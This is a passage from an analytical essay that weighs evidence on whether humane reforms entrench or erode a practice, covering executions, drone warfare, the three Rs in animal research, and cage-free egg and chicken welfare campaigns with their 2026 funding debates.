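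That update also describes growing secrecy, including bans on media witnesses. States have had serious failures to hide. On 30 September 2026 Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee. In November a chaplain in Texas heard Reinaldo Dennes beg the staff to kill him while they struggled to find a vein. Miller and Mesa (2026), in *Map of States With Most Executions*, report both cases. They also report a Gallup poll, taken after the Tennessee failure, in which 49 per cent of Americans supported the death penalty, the lowest share since 1971. Support had been 52 per cent a year earlier, so the failure can explain only a small part of a long decline.

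Condemned prisoners can speak, sue and give interviews, and their lawsuits created much of the cost that the Steikers describe. Authorities find it harder to control a regulation that gives a practice's victims the right to go to court than one that only makes the practice less painful.

### War under stricter rules

In *Humane* (2021), Moyn argues that making American war less cruel created a false reassurance similar to the one the Steikers describe. During the Vietnam War, reports of atrocities such as the My Lai massacre strengthened a movement that wanted the United States to leave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers and activists concentrated on torture and the prison at Guantánamo Bay, with considerable success. In a 2019 lecture, also titled *Humane*, Moyn points out that since the middle of George W. Bush's presidency, rules about how to fight have taken hold more than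 rules about starting and continuing wars.

President Obama banned torture, brought most troops home from Iraq and relied more on drones and special forces. In 2013 he announced that the United States would use drones outside war zones only when it was nearly certain that no civilians would die. Moyn thinks such limits made it easier for Americans to accept a war with no end date and no clear borders. He thinks this happened in both of the ways Tolstoy described, as campaigners tried to make the war more humane instead of opposing it, and officials and voters took its restraint as evidence that it was just.

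The fiercest replies concerned Michael Ratner, a lawyer who had won prisoners at Guantánamo the right to challenge their detention. Moyn suggested that this victory had helped to clean up an endless war. Joseph Margulies and Baher Azmy, who had worked with Ratner on these cases, answered that Ratner had opposed the wars throughout his career and had gone to court to stop several of them. They also thought it grotesque to blame a lawyer for getting a hearing for men the government was holding without charge. Ratner's record counts against the claim about the advocate's compromise, at least in his case, since he never stopped opposing the wars. It does not refute the claim about bad faith, because officials could use his victory however they liked.

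Critics have also questioned whether recent wars were humane. In December 2021, a *New York Times* investigation of Pentagon files showed that air strikes in Iraq and Syria had killed many more civilians than the military admitted. Moyn could accept this finding, since the appearance of restraint may be enough to reassure voters. But then the remedy might be to expose the deaths, as campaigners for humane war try to do. *Duped by Morality*, Tocqueville21's review of Moyn's book, describes how people used humanitarian claims both for and against war after 2001, but agrees with him that those claims have become a language of power.

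It is harder to separate the effect of humane rules from everything else that made these wars easy to ignore. Few Americans died in drone strikes, because the pilots were thousands of miles away. The country had no conscription, and it borrowed to pay for the wars. Any of these would explain the public's indifference at least as well as concern for foreign civilians. The United States had also fought long and brutal wars, including those against Native Americans and in the Philippines, before anyone seriously tried to restrain it. The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane* notes Moyn's own view that early efforts to humanise war largely failed, so for most of the time since Tolstoy made his prediction, there has been little humane war to test it on.

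Without the campaigns against torture, public disgust might have ended the war on terror sooner, or the war might have gone on just as long with more torture. Moyn shows that an earlier end was possible, but his evidence does not make it the more likely outcome. In September 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told generals that the country would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". This may provide a better test, because if restraint was keeping the public quiet, dropping it should revive opposition to war.

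Tocqueville21 (2021), introducing a forum on Moyn's book, asks whether liberals have put ethical war ahead of lasting peace. Moyn's answer depends on what he thinks is still wrong with war once it is less cruel. He suggests that Tolstoy ended up objecting to domination as well as cruelty. Suppose the United States could police the world with drones that arrested people and never hurt anyone. Someone who objects only to suffering would have little to object to, but Moyn would still object to one country ruling over others.

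People who live under drones can speak out, but with little effect. In October 2013 a Pakistani schoolteacher, Rafiq ur Rehman, and two of his children went to Washington to describe the drone strike that had killed his mother. Five members of Congress came to listen. A condemned prisoner can get a hearing in an American court, but Rehman had no practical way to do so. His neighbours could do little to make the strikes harder for those in charge to continue, unlike the slaves in Jamaica, who could put such pressure on slaveholders.

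### Animal experiments

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer, campaigned for strict limits on animal experiments in Britain, but the Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 disappointed her and others who had asked for a law. It required experimenters to have a licence, but officials soon relied on a medical research association for advice about who should get one. The number of experiments rose from about 300 a year in the 1870s to 19,084 in 1903. Cobbe decided that regulation was useless and demanded a complete ban. When her society voted in 1898 to work for lesser measures as well, she left and founded the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection.

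The increase does not show that the Act protected experimenters, though many came to value it. Laboratory medicine was growing quickly across Europe, including in countries without such a law. A weak reform made Cobbe more radical, as it had the abolitionists after 1823. But she had no rebellion or change of government to help her, and she never won the ban she wanted.

In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three ways to make animal experiments less inhumane, now known as the three Rs. Replacement means using something that can't suffer, such as cells in a dish, instead of a conscious animal. Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals. Refinement means causing less pain or distress to the animals that scientists still use. Russell and Burch thought humane methods also produced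 better science, because a frightened animal gives unreliable results.

British and European law now requires researchers to apply the three Rs of replacement, reduction and refinement. Opponents of animal experiments object that the scheme assumes experiments will continue, since it covers how to conduct them and leaves scientists to decide whether the research question is worth answering. Universities and drug companies mention the three Rs whenever the public asks about their animals.

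This charge fits refinement better than replacement. A laboratory that gives its mice better painkillers can answer its critics but still needs as many mice. A laboratory that can test a chemical on cultured human skin no longer needs rabbits for that test. Reduction is in between, because using fewer animals in each experiment may make it cheaper to run more experiments. Demand for new kinds of research can also easily outweigh the reductions in each study. British scientists carried out more than five million procedures a year in the early 1970s, about 2.6 million in 2001, 4.1 million in 2013 and 2.6 million in 2024. Much of the rise after 2001 came from breeding genetically altered mice.

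Governments have begun planning to end some animal experiments. In April 2025 the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. The plan started with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs that often behave differently in animals and people. In July the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, said it would stop inviting proposals that relied on animals alone. In December the FDA issued draft guidance that would let companies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys for some antibodies. A typical testing programme for one of these drugs can use more than 100 monkeys.

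Britain published its own strategy in November 2025, with £75 million to develop alternatives. It set a deadline of the end of 2026 to stop using animals in the standard tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy. Tests of botulinum toxin on mice are due to end in 2027, and the government wants at least 35 per cent fewer dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by 2030. The first deadline is the easiest to meet because laboratories already have approved replacements for those tests. Neither country has set a date for ending basic research on animals, which uses far more of them than safety testing.

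These plans are good evidence that replacement can lead towards abolition, one test at a time, but weaker evidence for the three Rs as a whole. More than sixty years passed between the book and the plans, and the FDA argued mainly that animal tests are slow, expensive and bad at predicting what a drug will do to people. Bans may also have produced replacements sooner than waiting would have. The European Union set deadlines for ending the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, the last of them in 2013, which forced cosmetics companies to spend heavily on other methods.

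Without the three Rs, scientists would probably have developed many of the same techniques anyway, because human cells are cheaper than monkeys and often more informative, but animals would have suffered more in the meantime. It is much less likely that experiments would have stopped. No parliament was close to banning them in 1959, and scientists could point to patients who hoped for cures, a powerful defence that the owners of sugar plantations never had.

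A laboratory animal can resist only with its body, and refinement may end that resistance. Keepers used to hold monkeys down or pull them to the front of the cage to draw blood. Many now use fruit to train them to hold out an arm. This is better for the monkeys, but visitors to the laboratory now see animals that appear to cooperate.

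## Whether welfare reform has prolonged or weakened animal farming

Francione expects cage-free eggs to reassure shoppers, who will then buy as many eggs as before, or more, and feel less need for a ban on egg farming. Reformers expect a campaign against cages to make people think about hens, perhaps for the first time, so that some eat fewer eggs and more people support the next reform.

Evidence could in principle distinguish the complacency prediction from the momentum prediction. If reform breeds complacency, people who hear about it should think better of how farmers treat animals, keep buying animal products and become less willing to vote for bans. If it creates momentum, they should think worse of farming, buy less and support bans more. The result could also be mixed. For example, news of a cage ban might make people more supportive of banning farrowing crates but less supportive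 of ending pig farming.

A cage ban usually makes eggs more expensive, and people usually buy a little less when prices rise. A fall in egg sales after a ban is therefore weak evidence that shoppers have begun to doubt whether they should eat eggs.

### What shoppers bought

Lusk (2011), in *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California*, used supermarket scanner data to study demand for eggs while California's 2008 vote on cages was in the news. In San Francisco and Oakland, demand for cage-free eggs rose by 180 per cent and demand for organic eggs by 20 per cent, while demand for other eggs fell. In Dallas, where there was no such vote, demand for cage-free and organic eggs hardly changed.

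The 180 per cent rise was small in absolute terms because few people had been buying cage-free eggs. Smith (2016), in *Models of Media Influence on Demand for Animal Products*, re-examined Lusk's figures and found that cage-free and organic eggs had each gained only about one percentage point of spending. Total spending on eggs in the area rose from $1.286 million a week before the coverage to $1.335 million after it began, an increase of almost 4 per cent that could easily be due to chance. Smith concluded that the coverage had moved some shoppers from one kind of egg to another without reducing overall demand for eggs.

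Lusk's model implies a small reduction in egg purchases, but this doesn't show that people wanted fewer eggs. For each additional article in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, the model implies that shoppers bought about 5,200 fewer conventional and speciality eggs a week and 3,550 more cage-free and organic ones, a net loss of some 1,670 eggs. Over the 28 articles in the data, that comes to about 47,000 eggs a week, just under 1 per cent of the five million conventional eggs sold. But the calculation assumes that people spend the same amount on eggs as before, so they buy fewer when they switch to more expensive ones.

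So total egg sales don't give much support to either prediction. Lusk's data also stop in January 2009, six years before the new rules took effect. Readers of the *Chronicle* were learning that hens lived in cages, and nobody could yet reassure them that the hens had been let out. The data are therefore a weak test of Francione's prediction, which is mostly about people who buy eggs after the reform.

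The study that Chiesa cited against Francione covers a much longer period, from 1982 to 2008. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk counted American newspaper and magazine articles about the welfare of cattle, pigs and poultry and compared the counts with demand for each meat. Their summary, Kansas State University's *U.S. Meat Demand* (2010), reports that coverage had no direct effect on demand for beef but slightly reduced demand for pork and poultry. A 1 per cent increase in articles about pigs went with a fall of 0.0146 per cent in demand for pork. Coverage of pigs grew by 181.3 per cent between 1999 and 2008, so demand for pork would have been about 2.65 per cent higher without that growth (181.3 × 0.0146). The figure for poultry was 5.01 per cent, but the statistical evidence was weaker. People spent the money on food other than meat, as an opponent of animal farming would hope.

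This is the best evidence from purchases for the momentum prediction, but Tonsor and Olynk counted every article about welfare, so one about an undercover slaughterhouse film counted the same as one about a company's pledge. They found that an article's effect lasted only into the following quarter. If that is right, demand stays down only while coverage continues. A reform that took the worst farms out of the news could let demand recover, unless campaigners gave journalists something else to write about.

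### What people said after reading the news

Experiments can separate the effect of news about reform from that of other news about farms, but they usually measure only what people say they think or intend. The charity Mercy For Animals recruited 1,600 people online and gave each one of six articles. Some read about companies giving up cages for hens or crates for pregnant sows, others about laws against cages or crates, and the rest about plastic bags. *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption* (2016) reports whether they then intended to eat fewer eggs or less pork.

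In *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) ran a stricter version and registered their predictions in advance. They assigned 1,520 Americans to read about cage-free pledges, hens in battery cages, or traffic jams. The main outcome was opposition to animal farming, which they measured with five questions, including whether people would support bans on factory farming, slaughterhouses and animal farming altogether.

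The effects in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers differ. An effect of 0.15 is small. If you picked at random one person who had read the article and one who had read about something else, the first would score higher about 54 times in 100.

| What people read | What they answered about | Effect | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges on cages and crates (Mercy For Animals) | Intention to eat fewer eggs or less pork | 0.15 | Unlikely, but close |
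| Laws against hen cages (Mercy For Animals) | Intention to eat fewer eggs | 0.40 | Very unlikely |
| Laws against sow crates (Mercy For Animals) | Intention to eat less pork | 0.28 | Unlikely |
| Cage-free pledges (Harris and colleagues) | Opposition to animal farming | 0.10 | Yes |
| Cage-free pledges (Harris and colleagues) | Support for further welfare reforms | 0.15 | Unlikely, but close |
| Hens in battery cages (Harris and colleagues) | Opposition to animal farming | 0.17 | Unlikely |

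None of these effects suggests that reading about reforms made people complacent. In both experiments, people who had read about reforms also thought worse of how farmers treat animals than people who had read about bags or traffic, likely because an article about giving up cages has to mention that farmers use them. This counts against Francione's explanation, which requires people to think better of how farmers treat animals after reading about reforms.

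The momentum prediction does only slightly better. Harris and colleagues expected news of reform to increase opposition to animal farming, and to do so more than plain news about cages. They found neither effect. On their seven-point scale, the effect of reform news lay between a fall of 0.07 and a rise of 0.35, which rules out a large drop in opposition after one article, but not a small one. They also found no change in how much meat, milk and eggs people intended to eat, whereas Mercy For Animals had found that people meant to cut down. Intentions are easy to influence in such a study because participants can guess what the researchers hope to hear, a problem that Mercy For Animals acknowledges.

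The experiments also don't test the effect of cartons and slogans, which most worry critics of cage-free marketing. PETA and Viva! complain that these show happy hens and leave out the cages, the beak trimming and the slaughterhouse. Such packaging could create a good deal of complacency even if news reports create a little momentum. Harris and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of American adults said that the animal products they bought usually came from animals treated humanely. Given how most American farms operate, many of them must be wrong, but a single survey can't show whether reforms caused their belief.

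There is a wider gap between what people say and what they eat. An earlier review of experiments found that information about farm animals fairly consistently reduced how much meat people reported eating or planned to eat. In *Meaningfully Reducing Consumption of Meat and Animal Products Is an Unsolved Problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. Across 41 studies, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. This finding counts against the hope that reform campaigns would turn people vegan as a side effect, and at least as strongly against replacing those campaigns with appeals to change diets.

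### California after the new rules

California's Proposition 2 took effect in January 2015, together with a law that applied similar standards to eggs from other states. Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk used 16 years of prices and production to forecast what would have happened without the rules. By July 2016, California had about 35 per cent fewer laying hens than they forecast. Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production* (2017) explains that farmers had started adapting before the rules took effect, often by taking one or more hens out of each cage rather than building barns. *six hens a laying* (2018), a post on a University of California blog, gives official figures showing that production fell from 5.27 billion eggs in 2008 to 3.47 billion in 2016.

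Hens in other states supplied most of the missing eggs, so the shortfall was less of a success than an opponent of egg farming might think. Shoppers paid about 22 per cent more on average between December 2014 and September 2016. The difference was down to 9 per cent by the autumn of 2016, according to *animal welfare laws may lead to higher egg prices lower production*, a summary from IFT, an association of food scientists. Supply had also recovered after an outbreak of bird flu, which may explain part of that fall.

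Estimates that Smith collected suggest that people buy only 1.5 to 3 per cent fewer eggs when the price rises by 10 per cent. A lasting increase of 9 per cent would therefore reduce Californians' purchases by about 1.4 to 2.7 per cent. California lost more than a third of its hens, but the country as a whole probably lost far fewer. The law succeeded in Balluch's sense, because it made eggs more expensive, but it also illustrates Francione's complaint that the market survives.

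Britain banned sow stalls, the narrow crates that hold pregnant sows, in 1999, well before the rest of the European Union restricted them. Over the next decade the British breeding herd shrank by nearly half. Shops imported more pork from countries that still used stalls, so for several years some of the pork eaten in Britain came from farms that kept sows in them. The ban was only one cause of the decline, since the strong pound and two outbreaks of animal disease also hurt British farmers.

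The rise in US egg consumption is consistent with the complacency prediction, but it doesn't show that cage-free eggs were the cause. Americans ate roughly 250 eggs each in 2008 and about 280 in the early 2020s, while cage-free farming grew from a few per cent of production to nearly half. But in 2015 the government's dietary guidelines dropped their numerical limit on cholesterol, and eggs remained cheap compared with meat. Either could account for the increase. To attribute it to cage-free eggs, we would need to know whether consumption rose more where people saw more of them, and national totals aren't broken down that way.

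### Reforms that hold and reforms that don't

Both predictions assume that the reform happens. Companies often promise improvements years in advance, and when they break a promise, shoppers can remain reassured even though the animals' conditions haven't improved.

Chickens kept for meat are the clearest case. Hundreds of companies signed the European Chicken Commitment, known in Britain as the Better Chicken Commitment, which required them to give up the fastest-growing breeds by 2026. Those breeds put on weight so quickly that many birds go lame or develop heart trouble. KFC, which signed in 2019, and other restaurant chains abandoned their British commitments in 2026, citing a shortage of slower-growing birds and the extra feed and emissions involved in raising them. Some companies had already switched, including Marks & Spencer, which has sold only slower-growing fresh chicken since 2022.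 According to forecasts summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum's *animal welfare* page, companies will fulfil few of the chicken pledges due in 2026.

Cage-free pledges have slipped too, as Hannaford's did, but farmers have carried out many more of them. This may be partly because a farmer who has torn out cages and built a barn would have to pay again to go back. A farmer who tries a slower-growing breed can return to the old one with the next delivery of chicks, about eight weeks later. This is a problem for the durability test, which favours projects that leave the industry easier to close, because the expensive barn that keeps a farmer from going back to cages also gives him a reason to stay in business.

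Laws hold up better than pledges, but they can still be suspended or challenged in court. Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days in February 2025 because bird flu had made eggs scarce, and in July the federal government sued California over the effect of the state's rules on egg prices. In England, the government promised in its December 2025 animal welfare strategy to move farmers away from colony cages and farrowing crates, the metal frames that confine a sow while she gives birth and nurses her piglets. Ministers then proposed to end colony cages by 2032.

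Reformers can fairly count this as some momentum. Britain went from battery cages to colony cages to a plan for no cages, and much of the industry had already moved away from cages because of pledges like Noble's before ministers acted. Francione could reply that farmers who installed colony cages for the 2012 deadline will have used them for twenty years, about as long as such equipment lasts. The new ban would then add little to what they were going to spend anyway, and every hen would still be on a farm.

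Campaigners have gone to court to try to get fast-growing chickens off English farms. Under an existing regulation, farmers may keep an animal only if they can reasonably expect, from its genetic make-up or physical traits, that keeping it will not harm its health or welfare. The Humane League UK argued that the government was wrongly tolerating breeds that fail this condition. The Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024, but the charity welcomed the judges' reading of the regulation, which it took to mean that farmers who keep such birds may be breaking the law. No minister has since told farmers to stop keeping them. In Denmark, political parties have pledged to phase out fast-growing breeds. If the pledge becomes law, Danish producers won't be able to drop it as KFC did, though shops might still import chicken from the same breeds.

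### Votes after a reform

If reform made voters complacent, support for later measures should fall in places that have already had one. It did not fall in California. About 63 per cent of voters there backed Proposition 2 in 2008, and about the same share in 2018 backed Proposition 12, which was stricter and also covered eggs, pork and veal from other states.

Voters have been much less willing to close farms than to restrict cages. In November 2024, about 85 per cent of voters in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, rejected Measure J, which would have phased out the county's large animal farms. A critic could argue that sixteen years of campaigns against cages had taught people to want better farms rather than fewer. But Sonoma held no such vote before 2008, so we can't tell whether support for closing farms had changed. Voters also had reasons to reject the measure that were unrelated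 to animal welfare, since farming is a large local employer.

Switzerland got rid of battery cages by 1992, earlier than almost any other country. In September 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end factory farming within 25 years by holding every farm, and imported animal products, to roughly organic standards. The government and the farmers' union argued that Swiss animal welfare law was already among the strictest in the world, and some opponents said that the country had no factory farms to abolish. They were using past reform as an argument against further reform, which is the form of complacency Francione describes.

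The same vote can also support the reformers' case. About 37 per cent of voters wanted to end factory farming, and no other country had held a national vote on the idea. Thirty years without battery cages may have made Swiss voters care more about animals, or they may have given up the cages early because they already cared more. Switzerland also makes it unusually easy to put a proposal to a national vote.

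No country has gone from reforming animal farming to abolishing it, so no study has followed the whole process. The research covers shoppers over months, readers over minutes and voters at a few moments, while the dispute is about what happens over generations. The difference in timescale matters for the earlier calculation of total harm, in which keeping about 80 per cent more hens over all future years would cancel the estimated relief from hurtful pain when farmers replace colony cages with barns. Nothing in the consumer studies suggests that people will start eating 80 per cent more eggs, and even the full 4 per cent rise in spending that Smith noticed would be far too small. But a cage ban could also reach that figure by making egg farming last 80 per cent longer than it otherwise would, and an experiment with news articles can't detect such a delay.

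### The argument over money in 2026

Donors have to decide without that evidence, and their number rose suddenly in 2026. Collectively Gary reports that a large funder, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, plans to give out more than $20 million a year, up from about $6 million in 2025. The essay attributes part of the wider rise in funding to people with shares in AI companies, and objects to where such money tends to go. It cites a 2024 survey in which 36 per cent of animal groups operated on less than $100,000 a year, and contrasts these groups with an incubator for new charities whose founders need not be vegan or "feel much when you see a chicken".

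That last complaint bears directly on the reform-without-endorsement view. If funders hire reformers who have no objection to farming, the campaign may look the same from outside for some years, but its staff will have no reason to keep campaigning once the cages are gone. But a hen gets the same perch whoever campaigned for it, and a charity that hires only vegans has far fewer engineers and lobbyists to choose from.

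Beyond Cage Free's September letter bases part of its case for plant-based campaigns on the urgency of climate change. It cites a Harvard study that found the world's meat consumption would have to peak by 2030 to avoid catastrophic warming, and no cage ban is designed to achieve that. Groups that have long promoted veganism, such as Viva! and In Defense of Animals, signed the letter alongside doctors and environmental scientists.

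Other critics were troubled that the large charities had narrowed their message. On *The Hen Report*, a podcast for animal advocates, Singer and Sullivan (2026) discussed how some major groups now present their mission as ending factory farming, and how far this has taken them from grassroots activists. Two weeks later, another episode, subtitled "Why Anti-Factory Farming Needs Diet Change", covered messages against factory farming that never ask anyone to eat fewer animals (Our Hen House, 2026).

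*EA Should Invest in Animal Liberation and Diet Change Advocacy*, a September post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the argument to the reformers themselves. It asked whether any other justice movement had ignored that it was a justice movement. Alistair Currie replied that it might be the most important post about animals ever on the forum. He thinks effective altruism has pushed the animal movement so far towards welfare that the movement is now "scared to say its own name". Nick Laing, who works on human poverty, also liked the question, but said that a thirst for justice moved him too and that effective altruism helped him act on it by finding affordable ways to fix the problem.

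Reformers reply by pointing first to results. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals Recap* (2026) credits campaigns aimed at food companies with "a strong track record of success" and a crucial part in the wellbeing of hundreds of millions of animals. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities estimated that such campaigns had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life for every dollar spent. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how many companies would keep their pledges. The retreat from the chicken commitments is a reason to expect less than the upper end, but critics would find even nine years per dollar hard to match.

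Reformers can also question what the alternative has achieved. Gallup found that 6 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4 per cent in 2023. The forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum give plant-based products a 2 per cent chance of reaching 10 per cent of American retail sales by 2031. Reformers argue that if people are not about to give up meat, refusing to ask for barns leaves hens in cages and gains nothing. Critics answer that vegetarianism stagnated in the same decades that the movement put its money into welfare. Francione predicted this stagnation, but it would also be expected if persuading people to change their diets is very hard, as the trials that Green and colleagues collected suggest.

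Reformers can pursue both better treatment of animals and an end to their use, with less conflict than the letter suggests. An experiment by Espinosa and Treich (2021) compared messages promoting each goal and found that both kinds weakened people's justifications for eating meat. A charity could therefore campaign against cages and recommend tofu in the same leaflet, as Animal Equality did with Noble, with little risk that one request would undermine the other. Animal Charity Evaluators warns, as critics might, that company campaigns need a long-term strategy to produce lasting change in the whole system.

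The new money also changes the choice. When funds were scarce, a grant for vegan education often meant one fewer campaign against cages. According to Collectively Gary, the movement's leaders now worry about having more money than good places to put it. If they are right, donors could pay for a study that randomly assigns cities to cage campaigns, diet campaigns or both, and tracks supermarket sales and support for bans for five years. It would cost a few million dollars, and we would learn more about complacency from it than from all the surveys so far, though we still would not know when egg farming will end.
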